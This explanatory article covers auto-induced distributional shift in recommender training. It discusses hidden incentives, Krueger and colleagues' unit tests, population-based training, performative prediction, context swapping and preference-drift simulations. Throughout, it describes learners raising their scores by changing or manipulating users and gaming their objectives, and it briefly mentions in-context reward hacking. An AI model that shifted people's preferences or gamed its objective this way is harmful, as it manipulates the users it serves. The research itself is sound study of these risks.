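# Auto-induced distributional shift and learned influence over users in recommender training

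## How a recommender can change the people it learns from

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see next, such as videos, songs, news stories or products, from a collection too large to look through. It follows a recommender policy, a rule (usually learned from data) that uses the person's past behavior to choose those items. Companies train and judge these policies by what users do in response, such as clicking, liking or watching to the end. These responses depend on users' tastes, and what users see also changes their tastes, so a policy learns from people whom its own earlier choices have altered. A policy can therefore raise its score by predicting users more accurately, which is usually all its designers intend, or by changing users until they are easier to predict or please. Designers can't tell from the score which of these has happened.

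### The feedback loop

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models the interaction between a user and a recommender as a loop. At each step, the user has preferences, represented as a list of numbers that assigns a value to every possible item. The recommender's policy produces a slate, which is a short list of items, and the user chooses one according to those preferences. The slate and the choice are added to the user's history, which the policy uses to compute the next slate. The user's internal state also changes in a way that depends on the slate, so the user is slightly different when the next slate appears. The company can record every slate and choice, but it never observes the preferences. If it later retrains the policy on those records, the new policy is trained on behavior that the old one influenced.

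An ordinary engagement score does not measure whether a change in the user is good or bad. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a policy that completely overwrote someone's preferences would count as performing well as long as the person stayed engaged.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

Distributional shift is a change over time in the data a learner receives. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for shift caused by the learner's own outputs. They contrast this with a crash-prediction system that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, where the weather causes the shift.

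Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) takes two forms in a recommender. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of users x. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. If the remaining readers are easier to predict, the recommender's accuracy rises even though it has not become better at predicting any individual reader. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), where y is what a given user likes or clicks. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which a single exposure to a fake news story made people more likely to believe it, which presumably makes them more interested in similar stories later. Both shifts can happen at once, and a rising click rate is not enough to tell which one caused it.

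Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) can be what the designer wants. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen, so the system changes its own data by making its predictions false. ADS becomes a problem when it improves the system's score without serving the designer's goal, as when a news recommender that should predict its readers' existing interests scores higher by replacing them.

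### Myopic and long-horizon training

Whether a learner comes to change its users in this way depends on what its training optimizes. In supervised learning, training reduces the learner's prediction error on past examples (who saw which item, and whether they clicked). The usual theory assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, a prediction cannot affect later data, so there is nothing to gain from changing users. The assumption fails for a deployed recommender that keeps learning from its own users.

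In reinforcement learning, the learner takes actions and receives rewards. Training maximizes a weighted sum of these rewards: the immediate reward, plus γ times the next, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. A myopic learner has γ = 0, so only the immediate reward counts. Long-horizon training sets γ high enough for rewards many interactions away to matter. Recommender policies have traditionally been myopic, though interest in long-horizon training has grown.

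Suppose a user clicks item A with probability 0.5 on any day. The user clicks item B with probability only 0.4, but seeing B today raises that to 0.8 tomorrow. A recommender that shows one item a day has four possible plans over two days.

| Today | Tomorrow | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| A | B | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| B | A | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| B | B | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

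A myopic learner compares click probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B each morning, so it shows A twice and expects 1.0 clicks. A learner that maximizes the two-day total shows B twice and expects 1.2, giving up 0.1 expected clicks today to make the user more responsive tomorrow. If tomorrow's click is weighted by γ, showing B twice is better whenever γ exceeds one third, so the learner doesn't have to weight future clicks very heavily. But the effect on the user must be large enough: if one showing raised B's click probability only to 0.55, the two-step learner would still show A twice.

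A recommender that optimizes over a longer horizon has more room to change its users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that no recommender can make a user addicted in a single step, but a capable system that optimizes over many steps could do so gradually.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

In this literature, "incentive" describes how behavior affects scores, not what software wants. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* to the extent that the behavior would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to perform the behavior more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner actually does so. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

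In the two-item example, there is an incentive to show B if clicks are counted over both days. Myopic training hides this incentive because the extra clicks come after the period it counts, while two-day training reveals it. Even when the incentive is revealed, the learner may not act on it. It may have too little data to detect the jump from 0.4 to 0.8, too little capacity to represent it, or a better way of gaining clicks. Negative findings are therefore hard to interpret. If a recommender shows no sign of exploiting its influence, its incentive may be hidden, or it may have a revealed incentive that it has not yet learned to act on, in which case more data or a larger model could change its behavior. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple test environments, in which a learner should almost certainly act on a revealed incentive.

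Hiding an incentive also differs from removing it. To remove the incentive to show B, a designer would have to change the facts or the score, for instance by making the system unable to affect the user or by penalizing the effect heavily. When the incentive is only hidden, showing B would still earn extra clicks, and the designer relies on the learning procedure not to find them. Krueger and colleagues compare this with the test set in ordinary machine learning. A model would score better if it memorized the test answers, so researchers keep the answers out of its reach. A change to the training procedure can expose a hidden incentive, even if nobody thought of it as a change of goal.

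### Influence as a side effect

Users can change even when the incentive to change them is hidden. Suppose the myopic learner does not know the click rates in advance and must occasionally show B to estimate them. Showing B once makes it the better item the next day, with a click probability of 0.8. The learner compares only immediate rewards, so it switches to B and stays there if the effect lasts. The user has changed as much as under the two-step learner, although training never credited the first showing of B with the later clicks.

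Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyze a full-scale version of this mismatch. Their recommender is a contextual bandit, a learner that uses each response to estimate how well an item suits a user, and balances trying uncertain items (exploration) against repeating the best so far (exploitation). It treats preferences as fixed, but the simulated users' preferences drift toward whatever they see. Under certain conditions the algorithm still learns what the population likes, but versions that exploit more can polarize the users. This mathematical result shows that a learner can systematically change users' tastes even if it has no representation of tastes changing. Because the model assumes that users drift, the result doesn't measure how far real people would move.

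This kind of influence can be separated from the kind that training rewards by asking what the learner would do without the influence. If B had no effect on the user, its click probability would stay at 0.4, and the two-step learner, once retrained, would go back to A. This shows that it had chosen B for its effect on the user. A myopic learner that already knew both click rates would make the same choice today as before.

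Removing a recommender's incentive to change users will not stop it from changing them incidentally. It also does not give the recommender an incentive to preserve their preferences. Krueger and colleagues often prefer that it have no such incentive, because a system rewarded for keeping people as they are would also have an incentive to shield them from good arguments and new evidence.

### Performative prediction

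A neighboring field studies the same feedback loop with different aims. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that estimates a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its own outcome less likely, as when a forecast of light traffic on a road draws more drivers to it.

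The central device is a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The model's parameters affect performative risk in two ways, through the model's errors and through the data. Idealized retraining ignores the second effect. Each round collects data under the current model, treats them as fixed, and fits the best model to them. If this process converges, it reaches a *performatively stable* model, which is optimal for the data it induces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of any model, and it may differ from the stable one.

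Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between the stable and optimal models with a biased coin flip, which can also represent a user's click. Users are of two types, X = +1 and X = −1. The model predicts a click with probability ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts behavior toward itself. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

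With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, 70 percent of type +1 users click under an uninformative model (θ = 0). Successive rounds of retraining give θ = 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching a stable value of 0.25, where the model correctly predicts that 75 percent will click. The optimal model, with θ = ⅓, predicts about 83 percent, but only about 77 percent click. Its expected loss is still lower, at 0.1833 compared with 0.1875 for the stable model, because its exaggerated predictions make users' behavior more lopsided and therefore easier to forecast, which outweighs the added error.

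*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits performative risk into two parts that match this trade-off. *Learning* means fitting the current data, and *steering* means moving the data to where the loss is smaller. Going from the stable to the optimal model in the example loses about 0.007 in fit and gains about 0.011 from steering. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to steer is present throughout, but round-by-round retraining hides it. Retraining still raised the click rate from 70 to 75 percent as a side effect.

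ADS and performative prediction thus describe nearly the same phenomenon, but the two fields define success differently. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the aim of *Performative Prediction* and its successors as finding models that do well on the distributions they themselves induce. For Krueger and colleagues, a model that does well by changing the distribution may have failed.

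The original framework also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This is false of the user in the two-item example, who clicks B with probability 0.4 on the first day and 0.8 on the second. Later versions of the framework can describe users whose behavior depends on past recommendations. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on the population's current state as well as on the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models, and uses listeners on music platforms as its example.

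### Where the worry came from

The concern that recommenders would learn to change people is older than most of this terminology. In *Unknowable Manipulators*, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) described the curation of a social network as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the state includes an estimate of the user's mental state, the actions are pieces of content and the reward is engagement or profit. They recalled a program that learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner, and suggested that similar programs might find comparable weaknesses in people without their operators intending it. They imagined, for example, a system that sells more energy drinks by disrupting users' sleep. They reported no experiment and based their argument on what reinforcement learning had done in games.

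Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, popularized a stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that the way for algorithms to maximize click-through is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," not simply to present what users like. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing ...*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that existing ones did. It argued that changing people is hard, and that any gain from doing so would probably be negligible next to noise and the larger gain from showing people what they already want. It added that introducing someone to a new video channel can raise later clicks without altering what the person wants. Click data alone cannot distinguish these cases. B's rise from 0.4 to 0.8 could reflect a new taste or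 the discovery of an old one. Russell later qualified his claim, saying in the World Economic Forum's interview *What is AI?* (2022) that algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built," and that the platforms' data were inaccessible.

Russell's argument also has a gap. He defines click-through as the probability that a user clicks on the items presented, which is an immediate reward, and a learner that maximizes only that would show item A. His conclusion follows only if training also credits a recommendation for later clicks. A designer can arrange this openly by giving the learner a long horizon, but other parts of the training procedure can have the same effect, even when every individual learner is myopic.

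## How selection among myopic learners can reward influence

Krueger and colleagues built two very small environments to test which training procedures keep the incentive to influence hidden. They call these unit tests, after the short checks software engineers write for single functions. In both, a learner can improve its later scores only by accepting a worse score now, and it passes if it ignores the later gain. Passing therefore means scoring lower over the whole run, which is the right result for a recommender meant to predict its users as they are. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had already designed an environment for this purpose in an earlier workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. They wrote that a second layer of learning on top of the first "can create a hidden incentive" to shift the data. In the later paper's terms, the incentive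 exists from the start and the second layer reveals it.

### A worse prediction now, a smaller loss later

The supervised test has no inputs. At every step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the mean squared error of its predictions, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂. y₂ is always drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. y₁ also has mean 0, but its variance depends on a hidden state s. When s = 1 the variance is σ², and when s = 0, y₁ is always 0. The learner's own prediction sets the state for the next step, which is s = 0 if ŷ₂ is above 0.5 and s = 1 otherwise.

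Both targets have mean 0, so predicting 0 for each gives the lowest expected loss at any single step, whatever the state. Predicting some other number c for y₂ adds c² to the expected squared error. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 now and removes σ² at the next step. If σ² is 1, for example, always predicting zeros gives an expected squared error of 2 per step, summed over the two targets. Keeping ŷ₂ just above 0.5 reduces this to about 1.25. The less accurate prediction of y₂ lowers the total error by making y₁ easier to predict, without making the learner any better at forecasting.

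The plain learner in this test uses stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which moves each prediction a little in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. For ŷ₂, the average direction is always toward 0. The calculation leaves out the effect of ŷ₂ on the next state, so the smaller loss that follows a high ŷ₂ never pushes ŷ₂ upward.

### A game against one's own last move

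The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The test has only one learner, and its own previous action, which it cannot observe, takes the place of the other player's move.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
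|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | +½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the reward by ½ at the current step and raises it by 1 at the next. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½. Defecting after a run of cooperation earns +½, but the next step starts from the upper row, where the learner earns −½ if it defects again and −1 if it cooperates. Defecting once and then cooperating therefore earns −½ over two steps, compared with 0 for steady cooperation. A learner with discount factor γ should cooperate if γ > ½. A myopic learner, with γ = 0, should always defect, which is the behavior that passes.

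Krueger and colleagues reduce the policy to one adjustable number, which sets the probability of defecting. They train it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely the higher the rewards that follow it. If the learner cooperates with probability p at each step, the reward table gives an average reward of (p − 1)/2, which rises with p. REINFORCE with γ = 0 still pushes p down, because it counts only the current step's reward, which cooperating always lowers by ½, and leaves out the gain of 1 that arrives a step later.

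In further experiments, Krueger and colleagues varied how cooperating affected immediate reward, so that in some versions it left the reward unchanged or even increased it. They used these versions as a baseline to distinguish a systematic tendency to cooperate from random or badly optimized behavior.

The plain learners, gradient descent in the first test and REINFORCE in the second, both passed. With rare exceptions, neither gave up present performance for later gains.

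### Adding population-based training

Engineers usually choose some training settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the model. In meta-learning, an outer loop of learning adjusts the inner loop that does the ordinary training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes population-based training (PBT), a form of meta-learning that works by selection. The unit tests use PBT.

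1. A population of learners trains in parallel for T steps, each in its own copy of the environment. T is the interval.
2. PBT scores every learner by its reward (or its loss, with the sign reversed) on the last step of the interval.
3. Copies of the top-scoring 20 percent replace the bottom-scoring 20 percent. A copy includes the learner's parameters as well as its learning rate.
4. PBT changes every learning rate slightly at random, and the next interval begins.

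The third step gives PBT more power than most hyperparameter tuning methods, which influence a learner's behavior only through its settings. PBT copies the behavior itself, many times during one training run. If a learner has come to cooperate by chance, PBT can spread its policy through the population, even though the inner loop would never have produced that policy.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. With PBT and a large population, learners often failed both tests, even though the rewards and the myopic inner loop hadn't changed. Failure required short intervals as well as large populations. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner with very good long-run performance, which selection then copies. Shorter intervals allow more rounds of selection and presumably leave the inner loop less time to push the copies back toward defection.

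PBT can favor cooperation even though it scores only one step and never sums rewards over time, because the last reward depends on the same learner's previous action. A steady cooperator is in the good state on that last step and scores 0, while a steady defector is in the bad state and scores −½. REINFORCE compares actions within the learner's current state, whereas PBT compares learners that have put themselves in different states, so the same reward favors defection under REINFORCE and cooperation under PBT. Similarly, in the supervised test, a learner that has kept ŷ₂ above 0.5 has an easy y₁ to predict on the scored step.

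To test whether the effect was specific to PBT, Krueger and colleagues replaced it with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop, which maximized the sum of the last T rewards. This also produced cooperation, but only for intervals longer than one step. They concluded that any sufficiently powerful outer loop can reveal the incentive. A designer who checked only the inner learner would have missed the incentive, because the behavior that training produces depends on the algorithm as well as the score.

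### Selection at every step

PBT revealed the incentive even at an interval of one step, where it cannot optimize over a longer period than the inner loop does. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that do no training of their own. After every step, PBT replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best. All five cooperate and earn 0 until learner 1 switches to defecting. It earns +½, the highest score, so PBT copies it onto another learner, say learner 2. At the next step, learner 2 defects in an environment where the previous action was cooperation and earns +½, while learner 1 defects after its own defection and earns −½. PBT then copies learner 2 onto learner 1.

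Krueger and colleagues stop here and write that the cycle repeats. Their reward table in fact implies an outcome still more favorable to cooperation.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copy after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, +½ | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 onto 2 |
| 2 | defects, −½ | defects, +½ | cooperate, 0 | 2 onto 1 |
| 3 | defects, −½ | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 1 |
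| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −½ | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 2 |

By the sixth step all five are cooperating again, and from the seventh they all earn 0. Each learner gains from defecting for only one step, and the second copy goes to a learner that was already defecting. After that, the remaining cooperators have the best scores.

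The example shows how cooperation can persist under PBT, but not how it could begin. Suppose the interval is one step and all five learners are defecting. If one switched to cooperating, it would earn −1 at once, and PBT would overwrite it before the benefit arrived, so a lone cooperator of this simple kind cannot take over. The experiments did not require one to, because the learners started with random policies and about half of them were more likely to cooperate than to defect. At an interval of two steps, even a lone cooperator would survive. It would earn −1 on the first step, but PBT would score only the second, on which it would earn 0 and the defectors −½.

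### Correlation without selection

Krueger and colleagues suspected that PBT was exploiting a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards even though it lowers the reward at the current step. To test whether such a correlation is enough to produce cooperation, they removed the outer loop and trained a single learner with Q-learning.

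Q-learning keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how good each action is. With γ = 0, an action's Q-value is the average of the immediate rewards that followed it. The learner chooses the action with the higher Q-value, except on one step in ten, when it picks at random to keep exploring. If the learner had cooperated on the previous step half the time, regardless of its current action, the Q-values would be the averages of the two columns in the reward table, 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the learner would usually defect.

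But the learner tends to repeat its last action. Over a whole run, most of the rewards for defecting come from steps that followed another defection (−½), and most for cooperating come from steps that followed cooperation (0). The two averages therefore describe mostly different states, so comparing them no longer measures what the learner would gain or lose by changing its action now.

Despite this bias, the learner keeps switching between cooperating and defecting. During a run of cooperation, an occasional random defection gets a reward of +½, and the Q-value of defecting rises until the learner switches. The first defection in a row gets +½, but each one after it gets −½ and lowers that Q-value. The Q-value of cooperating doesn't change during this time, because the learner updates only the value of the action it takes. Soon cooperating has the higher Q-value, and the learner returns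 to it.

In the runs that failed, the two Q-values stayed close together at about −0.07, and the learner cooperated roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time. This matches the formula (p − 1)/2, which gives an average reward of −0.07 when the learner cooperates on 86 percent of steps. In the runs that passed, the Q-values ended at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, and the learner almost always defected.

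Ten of 30 runs failed, but only with a special initialization. Without one of this kind, the learner always came to defect. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner an invented memory of defecting after a defection and receiving a reward of −½, and they set the starting state to cooperation. This made defecting look bad at first, while an initial act of cooperation carried no penalty. They extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 and still saw mostly cooperation, but they did not prove that it would last. The experiment shows that a learner can fail with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. It is much weaker evidence that Q-learning would do so in ordinary use.

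Theory helps to explain why the failing learners keep switching. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied environments that respond to the policy an agent follows, as when someone predicts the agent's choice in advance. They proved that learners that estimate the value of actions, as Q-learning does, can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that each action it takes is the best one given that the agent follows that policy. Steady cooperation in the unit test would not be ratifiable, because a learner that has been cooperating can always earn ½ more by defecting. If the theorem carries over to this case, cooperation can survive only if the learner's policy stays unsettled, as it did in the experiments.

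### Related results from economics

Later work has mostly examined related problems instead of repeating the unit tests. Economists studying whether pricing software might learn to keep prices high have found the same mechanism, but between two learners rather than between one learner and its past. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analyzed independent Q-learners playing the prisoner's dilemma with each other and found that they can fall into cycles with high rates of cooperation. When one learner starts to defect, the other soon follows, and both then lower their estimates for defecting. Their estimates for cooperating still reflect the period when both cooperated, so both return to cooperating. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*, and it requires no threat of punishment and no intention to collude.

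Their analysis also shows that the cycles disappear for algorithms that update their estimates for all actions equally fast, because no estimate goes out of date. This happens, for instance, when the learner observes what reward the other action would have given. Observing that reward would also remove the bias in the single-learner test, since the learner would see at every step that defecting gives ½ more.

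*Learned Collusion* (Compte, 2023) comes closer to the unit test's design. A single Q-learner's actions change a hidden state, but more slowly and less reliably than in the game above. The good state turns bad with probability 0.01 a step if the learner cooperates and 0.05 if it defects. The bad state turns good with probability 0.05 a step, and only while the learner cooperates. In one version, cooperating earns 2 in the good state and −0.5 in the bad one, and defecting earns 1 in either. A learner that always cooperated would spend five sixths of its time in the good state and earn about 1.58 a step, compared with 1 for always defecting.

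Starting from the bad state with a slight preference for defecting, Compte's learner received a reward of only 0.88 to 1.05 per step for every combination of learning speed and exploration that he tried. Cooperating occasionally in the bad state only confirmed that cooperation brings little reward there. More exploration helped the learner escape the bad state, but also made it return sooner. In one run with a favorable start and little exploration, the learner stayed in the good state for about 600 steps before leaving it. The learner gives weight to future rewards, but it cannot observe the state and keeps a single value for each action, so its estimate of future reward is the same whichever action it has just taken.

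Compte's results show that whether a Q-learner exploits its influence over a hidden state can depend on where it starts, which supports the more cautious reading of the 10 failures in 30. A learner may also fail to exploit its influence when its designer wants it to, so neither a discount factor of 0 nor one above 0 guarantees the intended behaviour.

### From unit tests to actual training

In the unit tests, a learner's influence always takes effect at the next step and depends on a single number. By contrast, people change slowly and unevenly, and a recommender chooses from thousands of items. Failing a unit test shows that a training procedure can reveal this kind of incentive, but not how often this happens on a platform or how large the effect would be. Passing also proves little about a richer environment, where a learner may have other ways of picking up the later effects of its actions.

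The tests also failed most clearly in populations larger than those in common use. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* used populations of between 30 and 80 for its reinforcement learning tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports good results from a population of only eight, in which the worst fifth copies the weights of the best fifth, as in the unit tests. It attributes the advantage to each learner making fewer updates and finds that selection was not needed. So the use of PBT does not by itself show that selection has shaped what the learners do.

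Practitioners often worry about the reverse problem, that PBT makes learners too shortsighted. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) calls greedy selection during training a key weakness of the method. In *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022), simulated one-legged robots often learned to stand up and collect the reward for not falling, but never learned to move. Longer intervals early in training reduced the problem. Those learners were meant to plan ahead, but frequent selection favored whichever had gained the most so far. In the unit tests, the inner loop ignores the future completely, so even a score from a single step can reflect effects of earlier actions that the inner loop doesn't take into account. PBT can therefore lengthen or shorten the effective horizon, depending on the learners it is applied to.

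Selection of this kind doesn't require PBT. Compte notes that companies use A/B tests to see whether modifying an automated system would raise revenue, and he treats this as a slower learning process on top of the system's own. When he lets two players choose a fixed bias for their Q-learners according to long-run payoff, they can end up cooperating more than standard Q-learners do. A company might similarly run two versions of a myopic recommender on separate groups of users for a month and keep the one with more clicks. If one version happened to make its users more responsive, it would have an advantage, and the company would be selecting for influence without giving any learner a long horizon. This extrapolates from the unit tests, which include no such case, and the effect would have to be large enough to stand out from ordinary differences in quality.

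There is also reason to think that myopic training offers real but incomplete protection. *MONA* (2025) proposes training agents myopically so that they have no incentive to exploit flaws in their reward through multi-step plans. The paper acknowledges that this is not a guarantee, because an agent may take the first step of such a plan by accident if that step is also rewarded in the short term. But it argues that a myopic agent is highly unlikely to find and exploit a harmful long-term strategy in the real world without explicit planning. The unit tests don't contradict this, since their long-term strategy is a single repeated action.

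A training objective can also be less myopic than it appears. Language models are trained to predict the next word fragment, but as the post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out, training also adjusts a model's earlier computations to serve later predictions that draw on them. The training text is already fixed, so the model is preparing for later text rather than changing it. Once a model is in use, its outputs do affect what it reads next. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, found that these feedback loops can lead a model to optimize an objective while causing harmful side effects. This happens while the model is running, without the rounds of training and selection that the unit tests examine.

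### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a countermeasure that keeps both the reward and PBT. In *context swapping*, N learners train in N copies of the environment, and after every step each learner moves to a different copy in a fixed rotation. If N is larger than the number of steps between PBT evaluations, no learner returns to the same copy before PBT scores it. Any later benefit from a learner's actions in one copy goes to the next learner that arrives there.

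Suppose a share c of the population cooperates. A learner then enters a copy whose previous occupant cooperated with probability c, so its expected reward is c − ½ if it defects and c − 1 if it cooperates. The learners now face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with each other instead of a game against their own past actions. Everyone would still earn more in a population of cooperators, but PBT ranks the learners against each other, and a defector earns ½ more on average than a cooperator.

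In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of learners without PBT. It also worked for Q-learning. The previous action in each copy now came from another learner, which removed the misleading correlation, and no run led to majority cooperation. However, learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time in a population of 10 with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this exception, which occurred even though the rotation was long enough. With so few learners, chance may play a larger part in which ones PBT copies.

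Swapping assumes that the copies of the environment are the same or similar and do not affect one another. It failed in the same paper's simulation of news readers whose interests and loyalty change with what they see. With 20 recommenders and an interval of 10 steps, no recommender returned to the same readers between selections, yet swapping made no noticeable difference to how fast or how far the readers changed under PBT. It mainly hampered learning in the recommenders trained without PBT. Krueger and colleagues had expected trouble because the copies start with identical readers but become different over time, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in the next. On a real platform, the groups of users would differ from the start.

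## Simulated news readers whose interests drift

In the unit tests, the hidden state improves only if the learner makes one particular choice, so a learner that exploits its influence is easy to spot. In the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, readers' interests drift no matter what the recommender shows them, so drift alone does not show that training rewarded it. Testing whether selection adds to the drift first requires knowing how far readers' interests would move under a recommender that gains nothing from moving them.

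### Drift that no objective rewards

Suppose a recommender learns nothing and shows one item forever. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out what happens to the user. They represent the user's preferences as a list of numbers p, one for each attribute an item can have (a film's genre, for instance), and the item as a similar list q. Both are vectors of length 1. The user's affinity for the item is the inner product p·q, which ranges from −1, when the two vectors point in opposite directions, to 1, when they coincide. Each showing changes the preferences to

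p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where the step size η determines how far one showing moves the user. A user who likes the item moves toward it and a user who dislikes it moves away, in both cases in proportion to how strongly they feel. Dean and Morgenstern took this rule, called biased assimilation, from research on how opinions polarize.

Under this rule, repetition always leads to an extreme. The user's preferences converge to q if the initial affinity is positive and to −q, the exact opposite of the item, if it is negative. Only a user whose affinity starts at exactly 0 stays put. When η is constant, the affinity aₜ after t showings satisfies

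1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a₀² − 1).

With η = 0.1, a user who starts with an affinity of 0.5 reaches 0.83 after 10 showings and 0.97 after 20.

The recommender therefore needs little information about its user. It can repeatedly recommend any item the user likes even slightly, and the user will come to like it strongly. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total gap between the user's affinity and a perfect score stays below a fixed bound, however long the recommender runs. If a platform gives each person the closest match from a limited catalog, people's preferences cluster around those items and their original differences disappear, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*. This differs from the polarization found in earlier research, where everyone saw the same content and the population split into two opposed camps. Personalized recommendations can produce as many clusters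 as there are items.

Recommending the closest match also shifts a user's preferences to match the item, unless they matched it exactly from the start. Dean and Morgenstern found that a random mixture of items can keep preferences near where they started, because pulls in different directions can balance out. This requires a sufficiently varied catalog and a user who becomes less impressionable over time.

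*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose interests change depending on what the user clicks. The user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the user clicks the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is ½ when μ = 0 and approaches 1 as μ grows. Each time the recommender shows the item, μ rises by δ if the user clicks it and falls by δ if the user ignores it, where δ is specific to the item. For an item with δ = 0.01 and μ = 1, the click probability is 0.73, so the average change is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about +0.005. At μ = −1 it is about −0.005. Interest therefore tends to keep rising once it is positive and keep falling once it is negative.

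Jiang and colleagues define two degrees of degeneracy in a user's interest in an item that the recommender never stops showing. Interest is *weakly degenerate* if it eventually strays past any limit, even if it later comes back. This happens if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. Interest is *strongly degenerate* if it goes to an extreme and never returns. This happens under the stricter condition that single steps have a maximum size and the average step stays clearly positive at high levels of interest and clearly negative at low ones.

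The click rule meets the stricter condition only when δ is positive. When δ is negative, the user tires of things, so clicking an item lowers interest in it, ignoring it raises interest, and interest moves back toward 0 on average. Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 and wrote that interest in every item would become extreme, but their theorem supports that claim only for the items with a positive δ, about half of the total.

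They then compared recommenders that each showed a simulated user 5 items at a time out of 100, for 5,000 steps. A recommender that chose at random caused slow drift, with interest rising in some items and falling in others. One that knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the top five caused much faster drift. Two standard bandit algorithms, which had to learn the interests from clicks, fell in between. With every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. The perfectly informed recommender gave no weight to later clicks, so accurate prediction of current interests was enough to speed up the drift.

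Drift was fastest under a recommender that ignored users' current interests and showed the items with the highest δ. Jiang and colleagues say it also maximizes long-run clicks, which would make it a clear case of gaining clicks by influencing users. But in their results, interest in some items fell sharply under this recommender, and users seldom click items they have little interest in. To maximize long-run clicks, a recommender would have to consider both δ and the user's existing interests.

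Behavior can narrow even when tastes don't change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) assume that each item has a fixed value to each user. The recommender changes the order in which items are listed. The user multiplies the value they expect from an item by n^(−0.8), where n is its place in the list, and takes the item with the highest product. If the user expects a value of 0.5 from the first item and 0.8 from the second, the products are 0.5 and 0.46 (0.8 × 0.57), so the user takes the first item despite expecting less from it.

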